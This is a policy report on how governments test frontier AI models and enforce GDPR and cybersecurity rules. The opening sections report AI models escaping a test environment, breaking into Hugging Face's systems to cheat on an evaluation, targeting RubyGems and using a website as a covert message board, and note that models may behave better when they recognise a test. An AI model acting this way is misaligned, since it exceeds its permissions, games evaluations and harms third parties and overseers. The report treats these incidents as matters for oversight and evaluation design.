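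The voluntary framework from the executive order of June 2026 is meant to let the government see leading models up to 30 days before release. This sets a maximum but no minimum, so a company could give a few days' access and still be taking part. Refusing altogether would be riskier, since the government used export controls against Anthropic that same month. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The public therefore can't know what companies hand over, who decides whether a result is bad, or what happens if it is. CAISSI also halted publication, which removed the other obvious way to find out.

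The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, also provides for private auditors. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

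The auditors could start a month before anyone has defined what they should audit, so it would have been better to publish the standards first. Missing the deadline would not in itself break a law, though the Federal Trade Commission might treat a broken public promise as deception.

The arrangement as announced also leaves each company to hire its own auditor. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. Auditors would then have less reason to please a company in the hope of more work. Voluntary industry fees would fund the clearinghouse. This is the weakest part of the plan, because the developer with the most to hide could choose not to take part.

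### What a power to test requires

A legal right to access a model is of little use to a body that can't test it properly. The EU regulation allows the Commission to specify how fast a model must respond and how much work it must handle, which both affect how long an evaluation takes. For example, an evaluation with 500 tasks, each repeated 20 times, requires 10,000 runs. If each run takes two hours, the evaluation takes just over eight days with 100 copies of the model working at once, but 83 days with ten copies, far longer than a 30-day window before release.

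The developer should supply the computing capacity to run its own model, since it already has the machines. The public body still needs its own computers for the test environments and for storing the results. It is usually safer to leave the weights with the developer, but the public body may sometimes need to run them itself, for instance if it suspects that the developer has supplied a safer version than the one on sale. It must then protect the weights as well as the developer does, because one government building holding several companies' models would be an attractive target for spies.

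Tests need enough runs to catch rare behaviour. A set of 100 runs will miss an escape attempt about 90% of the time if the model makes one in every 1,000 runs. Testers need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They also need versions of the model without its safeguards, because a refusal may hide an ability that a clever attacker could bring out. Some models can recognise that they are in a test and behave better, so the tasks have to look like ordinary work.

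The tests can be dangerous. The incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic happened while the companies were testing their models. To avoid causing another incident, a government tester that asks a model to hack a fictional company needs an environment with no route to the internet, staff who watch for an escape and a way to shut everything down.

Some findings will be too dangerous to circulate. If a model produces a working recipe for a pathogen, the body needs a secure room, security-cleared staff and at least one cleared person at the developer who can arrange a fix. It should write a short public version of its report at the same time as the secret one, because officials who put this off may never do it. Secrecy also complicates enforcement, because a company must be able to answer the evidence against it. A regulator should therefore look for evidence of the same breach that it can disclose,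 or at least show to the company's cleared lawyers.

The staff must be able to disagree with a company's own experts. A developer might report that its filter stops 99% of harmful requests, but that figure depends on who chose the requests and how many times an attacker may try. An evaluator must be able to rebuild the test with harder requests and explain the difference to a judge. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety in June 2026. Even with its 36-person evaluation unit fully staffed, the AI Office will need outside help when several major models arrive in the same month.

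### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies have begun to let independent evaluators work inside them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that bank supervisors place in large banks. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope.

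| Tester | Basis for access | What it can see | Publication | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Law | Up to everything employees can see | The Commission decides, but must protect business secrets | Required measures and fines |
| AISI | Agreement | What the developer offers | AISI publishes selected results | Advice to the developer and ministers |
| CAISSI | Agreement | Not public | Halted in 2026 | Advice; other agencies may act |
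| METR at Anthropic | Agreement | Similar to an employee | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | METR can publish |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Agreement | An agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential material and request delays | The assessors can publish |

The main advantage of evaluators working inside a company is that they can see what happens between releases. A government tester usually receives a finished model, whereas an embedded evaluator may notice that engineers are ignoring a warning or using a risky model internally. METR also has the right to publish without Anthropic's approval, which is a stronger right than any CAISSI has so far demonstrated.

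However, the comparison with bank examiners goes too far. Bank examiners work for a supervisor that can issue orders, and the bank can't ask them to leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. Embedded evaluators also lack a government's secret intelligence on weapons and foreign hackers, so they may not recognise a dangerous answer. Even a narrow right to redact could let the company remove the sentence that explains the risk.

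The two kinds of testing should support each other, but they compete for the same few experts. When the Commission appoints an outside expert to evaluate a model, it must consider the expert's contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. METR now works inside two leading developers, so the Commission would have to consider those ties carefully before hiring it to test either company's model or a competitor's. Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo Research, sits on the EU's scientific panel, which could raise the same question about independence.

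Governments should therefore train their own evaluators and require developers to let embedded evaluators contact the regulator directly. An evaluator who finds something alarming could then report it the same day, without first negotiating what to redact.

### The Hugging Face intrusion under three regimes

No public body discovered the intrusion at Hugging Face. The company reported a security incident in mid-July 2026, and on 21 July OpenAI said that its unreleased models had caused it during a test of their hacking abilities, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). Stan recounts that two models used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's working systems to cheat on the test.

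OpenAI reported the intrusion to the AI Office, since the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". But in May its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software library, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no incident report about it, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The public learned of the May incident only in September, from independent researchers. OpenAI said its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim of an attempted attack.

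Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported a third incident, in which its agents used a German-language website as a message board. Cornelißen, relying on Reuters, writes that OpenAI submitted a report, while Euractiv writes that it did not.

Part of the problem is that the reporting duty covers only "serious" incidents. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion but that future incidents may fall outside the duty. (Herbosch is a member of the EU's scientific panel.) A better rule would require a report whenever a model leaves its test environment without permission, even if it does no damage. Companies would report more trivial cases, but officials would hear about a May incident before September.

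The EU's AI Office could do little with OpenAI's report until its powers began on 2 August. Since then it has been able to demand documents and access, and it has demanded documents. There are two legal obstacles to a fine. The AI Act's research exemption may cover the test, although people familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. OpenAI could also argue that the Commission can't punish it for the intrusion, which happened in July, before the power to fine began. The Commission could more easily punish a poor risk assessment that continued into August, or a misleading answer in October.

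In Britain, AISI could ask OpenAI what had happened and offer to study the models, but it could not demand the logs. Neither AISI nor a minister could order the company to stop similar tests. The incident reporting in the government's October plan would address part of this lack of powers. The National Cyber Security Centre and AISI are also working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

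**The United States.** CAISSI could also only ask for answers, but the FTC could compel them through its consumer protection investigation, and the Commerce Department could use export controls. California's SB 53 looks like a better fit, but loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer can count without any injury if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably have disagreed about whether the intrusion met that test.

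All three regimes have trouble with the place where the harm began. The Commission's strongest orders keep a model off the European market, but these models were not yet on sale, and withdrawing them would not have stopped a test in an American laboratory. The model clause would have handled this better in principle, because it lets the Authority suspend a model that a company is still testing. OpenAI might still have resisted a foreign regulator's order about a test on American soil, and the Authority's main leverage would have been OpenAI's sales in its country. A small country would have much less leverage than the EU, so it has good reason to agree with other governments in advance on who may order such a test to stop.

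## Enforcing data protection law from complaint to paid fine

The AI Office gained the power to fine model developers only four months ago. Since May 2018, Europe's data protection authorities have been able to fine companies up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead authority for many of the largest platforms. By April 2026 it had imposed €4.04 billion in fines and collected about €20 million.

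### How a cross-border case works

A person can complain to the authority in their own country, wherever the company is based. If the case crosses borders, that authority passes it to the lead authority. Other authorities have sent Ireland's Data Protection Commission two-thirds of the cross-border complaints it has handled as lead authority since 2018, according to the commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

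The lead authority investigates, shows the company its provisional findings and considers the reply. It then sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. An objection must give reasons and explain the risk the draft would create for people's rights. The lead authority can revise the draft and circulate it again, this time for two weeks.

If the lead authority rejects an objection, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute. It normally needs a two-thirds majority and has one month, or two in a complex case. The lead authority must then issue a final decision that follows the Board's ruling.

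This procedure prevents a lenient lead authority from deciding alone on cases that affect people across Europe. But it lets authorities that did not investigate the company change the result, and it gives the company more steps to challenge in court.

Most cases end long before the Board gets involved. In 2025 the DPC concluded 208 cross-border complaints, 163 of them by amicable settlement. In a typical settlement, the company answers a request it had ignored and the person drops the complaint.

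### The Meta case, from 2018 to 2026

Before the GDPR took effect, Meta relied on users' consent to choose adverts based on their behaviour. It then rewrote its terms of service and claimed that the adverts were part of its contract with each user. Anyone who refused the new terms had to stop using Facebook or Instagram.

On 25 May 2018, the GDPR's first day, an Austrian complained about Facebook and a Belgian about Instagram. The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, was behind both complaints. It argued that Meta was forcing people to consent. The table follows the Facebook case.

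| Date | Step | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2018 | Complaint | |
| 30 May 2018 | Austria's authority refers the complaint to Ireland | 5 days |
| 20 August 2018 | The DPC opens an inquiry | Under 3 months |
| October 2021 | Draft decision, with a fine of up to €36 million | Over 3 years |
| 5 December 2022 | Binding ruling by the EDPB | About 14 months |
| 31 December 2022 | Final decision, with a fine of €210 million | 26 days |
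| April 2026 | Appeal pending and nothing paid | Over 3 years |

The Data Protection Commission's final decision (2022) gives the dates of the referral and inquiry, and The Irish Times' *EU privacy regulators instruct Irish DPC to revise decision in Meta rulings* (2022) gives the date of the draft.

In its draft, the DPC found that Meta had not told users clearly which legal ground it was relying on. But it accepted that a contract could be a valid ground, because personalised adverts were central to the service users had signed up for. Ten of the 47 authorities concerned raised objections, according to the DPC's *Inquiry into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*. (There were 47 partly because Germany alone has more than a dozen.) The objectors thought that Meta could run a social network without tracking people for adverts, so the contract did not make the tracking necessary.

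The EDPB agreed with them. It told the DPC to find that Meta had no valid legal ground for the adverts, to give the company three months to comply and to raise the fines. The Facebook fine rose from a maximum of €36 million in the draft to €210 million, and the Instagram fine from €23 million to €180 million, according to the EDPB's *Facebook and Instagram decisions* (2023).

Sweden's authority argued for a higher fine because it thought Meta had broken the law on purpose, but the Board found only serious negligence. The Board asked the DPC to find out whether it could estimate Meta's profit from the breach, since a fine far below that profit would have little effect.

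#### Two authorities in court

The EDPB also ordered a new investigation into whether Meta was using sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. The DPC refused and sued the Board, arguing that the Board could not send a national authority on an "open-ended and speculative investigation". In January 2025 the EU's General Court rejected this argument, holding that other authorities may object to the scope of an investigation and that the Board may require a wider one (see also heise online, *EU court backs EU data protectors over Irish regulator*).

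The ruling closes a serious gap, because a lead authority could otherwise avoid a difficult finding by never investigating the question. But the argument took two years and came after the DPC had finished its inquiry. Authorities should agree on the scope of a case at the start.

#### Two routes of appeal

Meta is challenging the DPC's decision in Ireland and the EDPB's ruling in Luxembourg. In the Luxembourg case, T-129/23, Meta argues among other things that the Board exceeded its powers, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. That case became more important on 10 February 2026, when the EU Court of Justice ruled in a separate case that companies can challenge the Board's binding decisions directly.

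The February case concerned WhatsApp, which Meta owns. The DPC began to investigate WhatsApp's transparency in December 2018 and, after a ruling by the EDPB, fined it €225 million in 2021. The General Court refused to hear WhatsApp's challenge to that ruling because it considered the ruling only an intermediate step. The CJEU's *GDPR* (2026), a press release, explains that the Court of Justice disagreed because the DPC had no power to change the EDPB's ruling. The case therefore went back to the General Court. More than seven years after the investigation began, that court had yet to consider whether WhatsApp had broken the law.

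WhatsApp called the EDPB an "unelected authority" and welcomed the chance to hold it accountable, according to The Irish Times' *WhatsApp wins right to challenge €225m Irish privacy fine* (2026). The demand for accountability is fair, because the Board can multiply a fine and someone must be able to review its reasons. However, Wilson Sonsini's *Court of Justice of the European Union Confirms Judicial Review* (2026) predicts that companies will now sue both the Board in the EU courts and the national authority at home. Legislators who create a similar board in another field should let one court review the whole decision.

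#### What changed for users

The order to comply affected Meta sooner than the fine did. In April 2023 the company stopped relying on its contract with users and instead claimed a "legitimate interest" in showing them personalised adverts. Norway's authority temporarily banned this in July, and in October the EDPB had the ban extended across the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). In November Meta began to let European users choose between consenting to personalised adverts and paying for a version without adverts.

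Users got some choice five and a half years after the first complaint, but they had to pay to refuse. Meta is also contesting the extended ban, and the General Court heard that case in March 2026, according to MLex's *EU court hears Meta's challenge to EDPB decision to extend targeted-ad ban* (2026).

### Why so little money arrives

A fine from Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) becomes payable only after a court confirms it. The DPC must apply to the Circuit Court for confirmation unless the company appeals, in which case the DPC has to wait for the outcome. The company then has 28 days from the payment notice to pay, and the money goes to the Irish treasury.

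The Data Protection Commission's *Fines* page lists 35 entries since 2020, with their status in April 2026.

| Status | Entries | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 21 | €20.1 million |
| Under appeal | 12 | €4.02 billion |
| Awaiting court confirmation | 2 | €0.1 million |

The DPC has collected most of its fines by number but only 0.5% by value. A single €17 million payment by Meta makes up most of the amount collected. Eleven of the 12 entries under appeal concern Meta, WhatsApp, TikTok or LinkedIn, and the twelfth is a fine on a government department. The DPC had collected €19.9 million by October 2024, according to The Irish Times' *Data watchdog collects only €19.9m out of €3.26bn in fines* (2024), and the amount has barely risen since.

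The DPC may still win these appeals and collect the money, so the low percentage is better evidence of delay than of failure. Some of the delay comes from basic questions that Irish law left open. In December 2025 the High Court spent three days on LinkedIn's appeal against a €310 million fine without reaching the substance of the case. It had to consider what kind of appeal a company can bring, how closely a judge should review the DPC's decision and whether the company can introduce new evidence. Legislators can save years by answering these questions in the law that creates the regulator.

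Companies may also prefer to wait. Meta persuaded the High Court to adjourn one of its appeals until the EU courts had decided the WhatsApp case. The DPC challenged that ruling, and the Court of Appeal overturned it in May 2025, holding that judges should grant such pauses sparingly.

A fine is paid much sooner after the DPC's decision if nobody appeals. In June 2025 the DPC fined the City of Dublin Education and Training Board, a public body, €125,000 for failing to protect the data of about 13,000 student grant applicants. The board did not appeal, a court confirmed the fine in December, and the board paid before the end of the year. But the board had reported the breach in November 2018, so the DPC took more than six years to decide the case, even though no foreign authority could object.

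### Ordinary cases and a few huge fines

The DPC's figures for 2025 show how few cases end in a fine. Each figure counts events in that year, so the fines mostly concern complaints and breaches from earlier years.

| Ireland, 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| New cases, including requests for advice | 16,160 |
| Cases that became formal complaints | 3,385 |
| Complaints concluded | 2,569 |
| Final decisions after an inquiry | 10 |
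| Decisions with a fine | 4 |
| Fines collected | 1 |

A fine would be the wrong response to most of these complaints. About 42% of those made under the GDPR were about people's requests for copies of their own data, and many arose from a dispute with an employer or over money. A letter from the regulator can often get the person their data.

The backlog is more worrying. The DPC received about 800 more complaints than it concluded and ended the year with 87 inquiries open. At ten final decisions a year, those inquiries would take almost nine years to finish. The pace may improve, because the DPC also issued 92 provisional decisions.

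The resources of Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) have not kept up with demand. New cases rose by 45% in 2025, while its budget rose by less than 4%, to €29.1 million. It had 295 staff at the end of the year. The DPC says that many people now use AI to write their complaints, which makes the paperwork longer and sometimes produces invalid requests. Regulators that plan staffing from past caseloads should allow for the extra work.

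Other authorities have similar problems. FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, interviewed staff at authorities in all 27 member states for a 2024 study. Many said they lacked the staff and money to do all their work, and that complaints left them little time for their own investigations. The EDPB's secretariat had 47 staff in 2025, including people who supported it from another EU body. In the EDPB's *Clarity in action* (2026), the secretariat's head, Isabelle Vereecken, says she would advise her younger self to "start bigger, in particular with staff budget requests".

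#### Fines across Europe

The EDPB lists 2,161 fines for 2025, worth €1.161 billion. (The accompanying text gives €1.146 billion, but the national figures add up to the higher amount.) Ireland and France account for 88% of the money.

| Country | Fines | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 4 | €530.8 million | €132.7 million |
| France | 84 | €486.9 million | €5.8 million |
| Germany | 499 | €48.1 million | €96,000 |
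| Spain | 324 | €45.2 million | €140,000 |
| Slovakia | 542 | €0.5 million | €865 |

The averages for Ireland and France are misleading because fines against three companies make up about 87% of the European total. Ireland fined TikTok €530 million for sending Europeans' data to China, and France fined Google €325 million and the clothing retailer Shein €150 million for breaking cookie rules. Without these three fines, the average European fine was about €72,000.

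France's data protection regulator could act against Google without going through the Irish regulator because the cookie rules come from a separate EU directive that has no lead-authority system. This made the case simpler, but it also means a company can face different authorities in different countries over the same cookie banner.

The number of fines is not a good measure of effort either. Slovakia imposed more fines than any other country, but most were tiny. Denmark reported only two, partly because its authority has to refer cases to the police and the courts instead of imposing a fine itself.

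Data protection authorities registered 414 new cross-border cases in 2025, up from 350 in 2024, according to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*. They also reached 572 final decisions under the lead-authority system. Complaint numbers are harder to compare because authorities have counted complaints differently. In 2025 they were working on common definitions.

### The case against the authorities, and their reply

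noyb calculated in January 2025 that only 1.3% of the cases before European authorities between 2018 and 2023 had led to a fine. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights group, focused on Dublin. In 2021 it reported that 98% of the major EU cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved, and called the country the bottleneck of European enforcement.

The DPC's newer figures look much better. By the end of 2025 it had concluded 79% of the valid cross-border complaints for which it was the lead authority. But the two percentages measure different things, because the DPC counts every small complaint it settled amicably. A settlement works well for someone who only wants an account deleted, but it does little for other users whom the company treats the same way. An authority should therefore check for a wider problem before closing the file.

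The authorities blame procedure, appeals and resources, and all three explanations are partly right. Hearing a company's reply takes time, and according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026), the DPC said that most uncollected fines were under appeal.

But foreign objections and appeals can't explain the three years between the opening of the Facebook inquiry and the draft decision. The DPC itself considered the facts "simple and not in dispute", so it mainly had to settle a legal question. I think the critics are right about this stage. A staff shortage may have contributed to the delay, but a bigger budget would not have settled the disagreement about Meta's contract.

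The evidence of leniency is less clear. The EDPB raised the fines on Meta more than sixfold, which suggests that the DPC had set them far too low. Yet most of the authorities concerned did not object to the DPC's view of the contract, and the General Court has not yet ruled on Meta's challenge. If Meta wins on the contract question, the DPC's more cautious draft may look better.

The EDPB has not had to issue a binding decision since 2023, and sees this as progress towards consensus. That is plausible, because the early rulings settled several legal questions and lead authorities learned from them what other authorities would accept. But authorities could also be avoiding difficult cases, and the total number of decisions is consistent with both explanations.

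### New deadlines from April 2027

The EU's regulation on GDPR procedure, Regulation 2025/2518, addresses many of these problems. It entered into force on 1 January 2026 and applies from 2 April 2027. The lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more in complex cases. A simpler procedure for straightforward cases has a limit of 12 months.

The regulation also sets common rules on what a valid complaint must contain, so that the Austrian authority cannot accept one that the Irish authority would reject as incomplete. Lead authorities will have to send the other authorities a summary of the main issues early in a case, so disputes about scope should surface earlier. Companies and complainants get clearer rights to comment before a decision. Authorities can close a complaint early if the company has ended the breach and the complainant does not object.

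The DPC took more than three years to produce its draft on Facebook. These rules would have given it at most 27 months, saving about a year. The new deadlines do not apply to court appeals, and the appeal is now the longest stage in the Meta case. They also do not trigger an automatic decision if the authority is late.

noyb argued during the negotiations that the extra procedural steps could make enforcement even slower. This is a reasonable concern, because each new right to comment gives a company another possible ground of appeal. The DPC and the other authorities should publish how many cases meet the deadline and how long the late ones take. Otherwise, an extension meant for complex cases could easily become routine.

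### Reprimands, small fines and settlements

Since 2022 the UK regulator has generally reprimanded public bodies instead of fining them, except in the worst cases. A reprimand is a formal statement that an organisation broke the law. In 2024 the regulator fined the Police Service of Northern Ireland £750,000 for accidentally publishing details of all its officers and staff. It said the fine would have been £5.6 million without this policy.

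Fining a police force millions can hurt the public again after the original violation. The fine may also achieve little if the money goes back to the state. The fine on the Dublin education board, for example, went to the same treasury that pays for Irish public services. But a reprimand alone is too weak for an organisation that has ignored earlier warnings. It should come with an order to fix the problem by a set date, and an inspector should check the result.

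Reprimands make less sense for large companies. The DPC, which can now issue them without a full inquiry, reprimanded Vodafone after the company left a stranger's email address in a customer's account for two years. Vodafone also failed to answer five requests for information. A small fine would have given it more reason to improve its procedures.

France has a good way to impose such fines. Since 2022, one member of the sanctions committee at the CNIL, its data protection authority, has been able to decide straightforward cases alone, usually without a hearing. The fine cannot exceed €20,000, and the CNIL does not publish the company's name. In 2024 the CNIL used this simplified procedure for 69 of its 87 sanctions.

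The low cap makes a quick procedure fair, because a company has less to lose from a mistake. The procedure's weakness is that customers never learn who broke the law. Ireland, by contrast, has to take even its smallest fines to court, including one of only €1,500. A better rule would make small fines payable automatically if the company does not appeal within a month.

California voters created a dedicated privacy agency in 2020. It can investigate companies and fine them under the state's privacy law, while the attorney general can sue them under the same law. In September 2025 the agency announced a $1.35 million settlement with Tractor Supply, a retailer that had failed to honour customers' requests to stop selling their data. The company also agreed to change its practices.

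A settlement avoids years of appeals and does not need approval from dozens of other authorities. But the company has to agree to it, so the agency may accept less than it could win in court. California's agency has also tried to reduce the need for individual complaints. Its online service lets a resident send one deletion request to all registered data brokers, which are companies that trade in personal data. The brokers have had to process these requests since August 2026.

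I would have a new authority use the French procedure for small breaches and negotiate settlements for larger ones, as long as it publishes the settlement terms. It could then keep its best investigators for the few companies that are likely to fight.

### What a distant fine is worth

A company deciding whether to break the law may care less about the maximum fine than about the chance of paying it and the wait beforehand. A simple formula gives the expected cost in today's money:

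> cost today = fine × chance of a fine × chance it survives appeal ÷ (1 + annual discount rate)^years of delay

Suppose a company risks a €100 million fine. The authority has a 10% chance of imposing it, and the fine, if imposed, has an 80% chance of surviving an appeal. The company would pay after five years, and it discounts future costs by 8% a year because it can invest the money in the meantime. The expected cost is €8 million before discounting and about €5.4 million after.

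| Change | Expected cost today |
|---|---|
| None | €5.4 million |
| Fine always survives appeal | €6.8 million |
| Half the delay | €6.6 million |
| Twice the chance of a fine | €10.9 million |
| Half the delay and twice the chance | €13.2 million |

Doubling the chance of a fine raises the expected cost of a breach much more than halving the delay does. It has the same effect as doubling the fine, but the authority can do it without asking parliament to raise the maximum. If the breach would earn the company €20 million today, the chance of a fine would have to rise to about 37% for the expected cost to match the gain.

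Legislators could also charge interest on fines during an appeal. At 8% a year, interest would bring the expected cost back to €8 million however long the case took. Companies could still appeal but would no longer profit from the delay.

The model's most important omission is an order to stop processing data. It also leaves out legal fees, compensation claims, bad publicity and the possibility that the company will break the law again. It assumes that managers calculate like investors, but an executive who expects to leave in two years may ignore a fine due in five.

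Suppose the unlawful practice earns €10 million a year and would otherwise continue indefinitely. If an order stops it after five years, the company loses later profits worth about €85 million today. With the same 8% chance of a decision that survives appeal, this loss adds about €6.8 million to the expected cost, more than the fine adds. A company whose whole business depends on the practice would lose far more.

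The total of fines collected does not capture every result of enforcement, since orders can also take effect before a fine is paid. DPC inspectors visited Sligo County Council in June 2025 and later confirmed that it had corrected its unlawful use of security cameras, although no court had confirmed its €29,500 fine by April 2026. After a television report in September 2025 about the sale of phone location data, the DPC persuaded the company involved to suspend its processing of Irish users' data.

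Courts can also delay orders. The DPC's TikTok decision ordered the company to suspend data transfers to China if it did not comply within six months. TikTok told the High Court that it would have to move thousands of staff and spend billions of dollars, and that it could not reverse these steps if it later won. In November 2025 the court put the order on hold, but required TikTok to tell users more about the transfers and to help get the appeal heard quickly. The next month, the Supreme Court agreed to hear the DPC's challenge to that pause. A judge who suspends an order should also set a date for the full appeal, because people's data can keep leaving Europe until the appeal is decided.

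## Running a national cybersecurity agency

A national cybersecurity agency's work includes helping victims while an attack is under way, whereas a data protection authority usually judges what a company did months or years ago. The cybersecurity agency therefore needs staff on duty at night, and victims have to be willing to call them.

### Six functions

Every country needs roughly the same six functions, though it may divide them among several bodies.

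| Function | What the staff do | What they need most |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting incident reports | Take reports at any hour and look for the same attacker in several of them | A simple form and victims' trust |
| Warning and responding | Alert likely victims and help the worst hit remove an intruder | Current contact details and experienced responders |
| Publishing known exploited vulnerabilities | Confirm that attackers are using a flaw and tell owners to fix it first | Evidence from victims and security firms |
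| Testing networks | Scan systems from outside, or break in with the owner's permission | Skilled testers |
| Setting standards | Write down the protections an organisation should have | Engineers who know what operators can afford |
| Supervising operators | Inspect, order repairs and impose fines | Legal powers and evidence that survives an appeal |

The agency's functions depend on one another. Reports from three water companies may show that attackers are using the same flaw, and testers can then look for it at others. Without such reports, the testers may not know what to look for.

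CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities is useful because it is short. Researchers published about 40,000 new software flaws in 2024, far more than any department could fix at once. CISA lists a flaw only if it has an official identification number, attackers are using it and owners can do something about it. *Testimony of Madhu Gottumukkala* (2026), given to a House subcommittee in February, reported that the agency had added 257 flaws since President Trump took office, or nearly five a week.

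The list is only advice for companies, but CISA can give binding orders to federal civilian departments. It issued three emergency directives in 2025. In February 2026 it ordered departments to deal with edge devices, such as routers and firewalls, that no longer receive security updates.

### One flaw, from private report to patched computers

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that many thousands of programs use to record events. An attacker who got a program to record a specially written line of text could take over the computer.

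An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw privately to Log4j's volunteer developers on 24 November 2021. Private reports give developers time to prepare a fix before criminals learn of a flaw. But details of this flaw spread online on 9 December, a day before the developers announced a fix. CISA put the flaw on its list on 10 December and gave federal civilian departments until 24 December to deal with it.

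Many departments did not know which of their products contained Log4j, so CISA published a list of affected products that companies and researchers could add to. On 17 December it issued an emergency directive requiring departments to update, protect or remove vulnerable internet-facing software by 23 December and report on their work by 28 December. Log4j's developers had found that their first fix was incomplete, so some teams had to update the same software again. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and company experts that studied the response, reported in 2022 that one cabinet department had spent 33,000 hours responding.

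In November 2022 CISA and the FBI revealed that hackers backed by Iran had entered a federal agency that February, through a server that still had the flaw two months after the deadline for fixing it. CISA had found the intrusion by reviewing past data from its own sensors on federal networks. A cybersecurity agency should therefore close a case only when its own scans confirm the department's report. It should keep scanning afterwards, because someone may restore an old version of the software from a backup.

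### A trusted helper or a supervisor

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations, helps victims and writes the Cyber Assessment Framework, which regulators use to judge how well an operator protects itself. The NCSC can't fine anyone; about a dozen regulators enforce the rules. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, a record of a Lords debate, lists the sectors these rules cover: energy, health, transport, drinking water, digital infrastructure and some digital services.

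The arrangement lets a victim show the NCSC's engineers an embarrassing mistake without revealing it directly to an inspector. However, the best experts may see a dangerous weakness and be unable to order a repair. The regulators can order one, but each has to find its own cyber specialists.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would keep this division and give the regulators more to enforce. It would extend regulation to data centres and managed service providers, which run other organisations' computer systems. As introduced, it would raise the maximum fine from £17 million to the higher of £17 million and 4% of worldwide turnover. Organisations would have to send a first report within 24 hours of learning of an incident and a fuller one within 72 hours, and the NCSC would receive both, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).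 They would also have to report a serious intrusion that had not yet interrupted any service, which is valuable because an intruder may wait for months before doing visible damage.

The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* dates the Lords' version to 17 June. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and Business Quarter reported that the Lords would examine the Commons' changes on 7 December. In October, the government had tabled an amendment to help it learn how AI cyber incidents happen. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow, so companies will not know their exact duties for some time.

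NIS2 gives national authorities much more direct power. They can inspect "essential" organisations, such as large energy companies, before anything has gone wrong. Their powers include random checks, security audits, scans and demands for documents. They can set a deadline for fixing problems and, if the organisation misses it, seek to have its chief executive temporarily banned from management. "Important" organisations, such as many food producers, face inspection only after evidence that they have broken the rules. Countries must set their maximum fines at or above the levels in NIS2.

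| Body | Inspections | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC (UK) | Only by consent | None |
| UK sector regulators | Yes | £17 million; the bill would add the 4% alternative |
| NIS2 authorities, essential organisations | At any time | At least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| NIS2 authorities, important organisations | After evidence of a breach | At least €7 million or 1.4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
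| CISA (US) | By consent, for companies | None |

NIS2 also lets a country put its incident response team inside the body that supervises operators, as Italy does. That saves a small country from hiring two sets of experts, but it may discourage companies from asking the team for help.

### Why companies keep quiet

A company can decide whether to report an attack on purely financial grounds. Suppose the agency's help would save the company €400,000. If the company reports the attack, it faces a 30% chance of a €2 million fine for poor security, an expected cost of €600,000. If it stays silent, there is a 5% chance that the regulator finds out and fines it €3 million, an expected cost of €150,000. Reporting adds €450,000 to the expected fines and saves only €400,000, so the company stays silent.

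Legislators can change this result in two ways. If they stop the regulator from using the report as evidence, the chance of a fine after reporting might fall to 10%. Reporting would then add only €50,000 to the expected fines, and the company would call the agency. Or they could raise the fine for concealment to €12 million, which would make the expected fines equal for both choices, before counting the value of the agency's help. The first method is better for an honest victim, while the second also affects companies that don't want help.

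NIS2 provides that "the mere act of notification" must not increase a company's liability. The company can't be punished for reporting, but it can still be fined for poor security that its report reveals. Under the directive, the response team should in return answer within 24 hours where possible and offer guidance if the company asks for it.

In Britain, the NCSC and the information commissioner signed an agreement in 2023. The NCSC promised not to pass on information that a company had shared in confidence unless the company consented. The commissioner promised to look at how cooperation with the NCSC could reduce a penalty. Both promises are sensible, but an agreement between two public bodies is easier to change than a statute.

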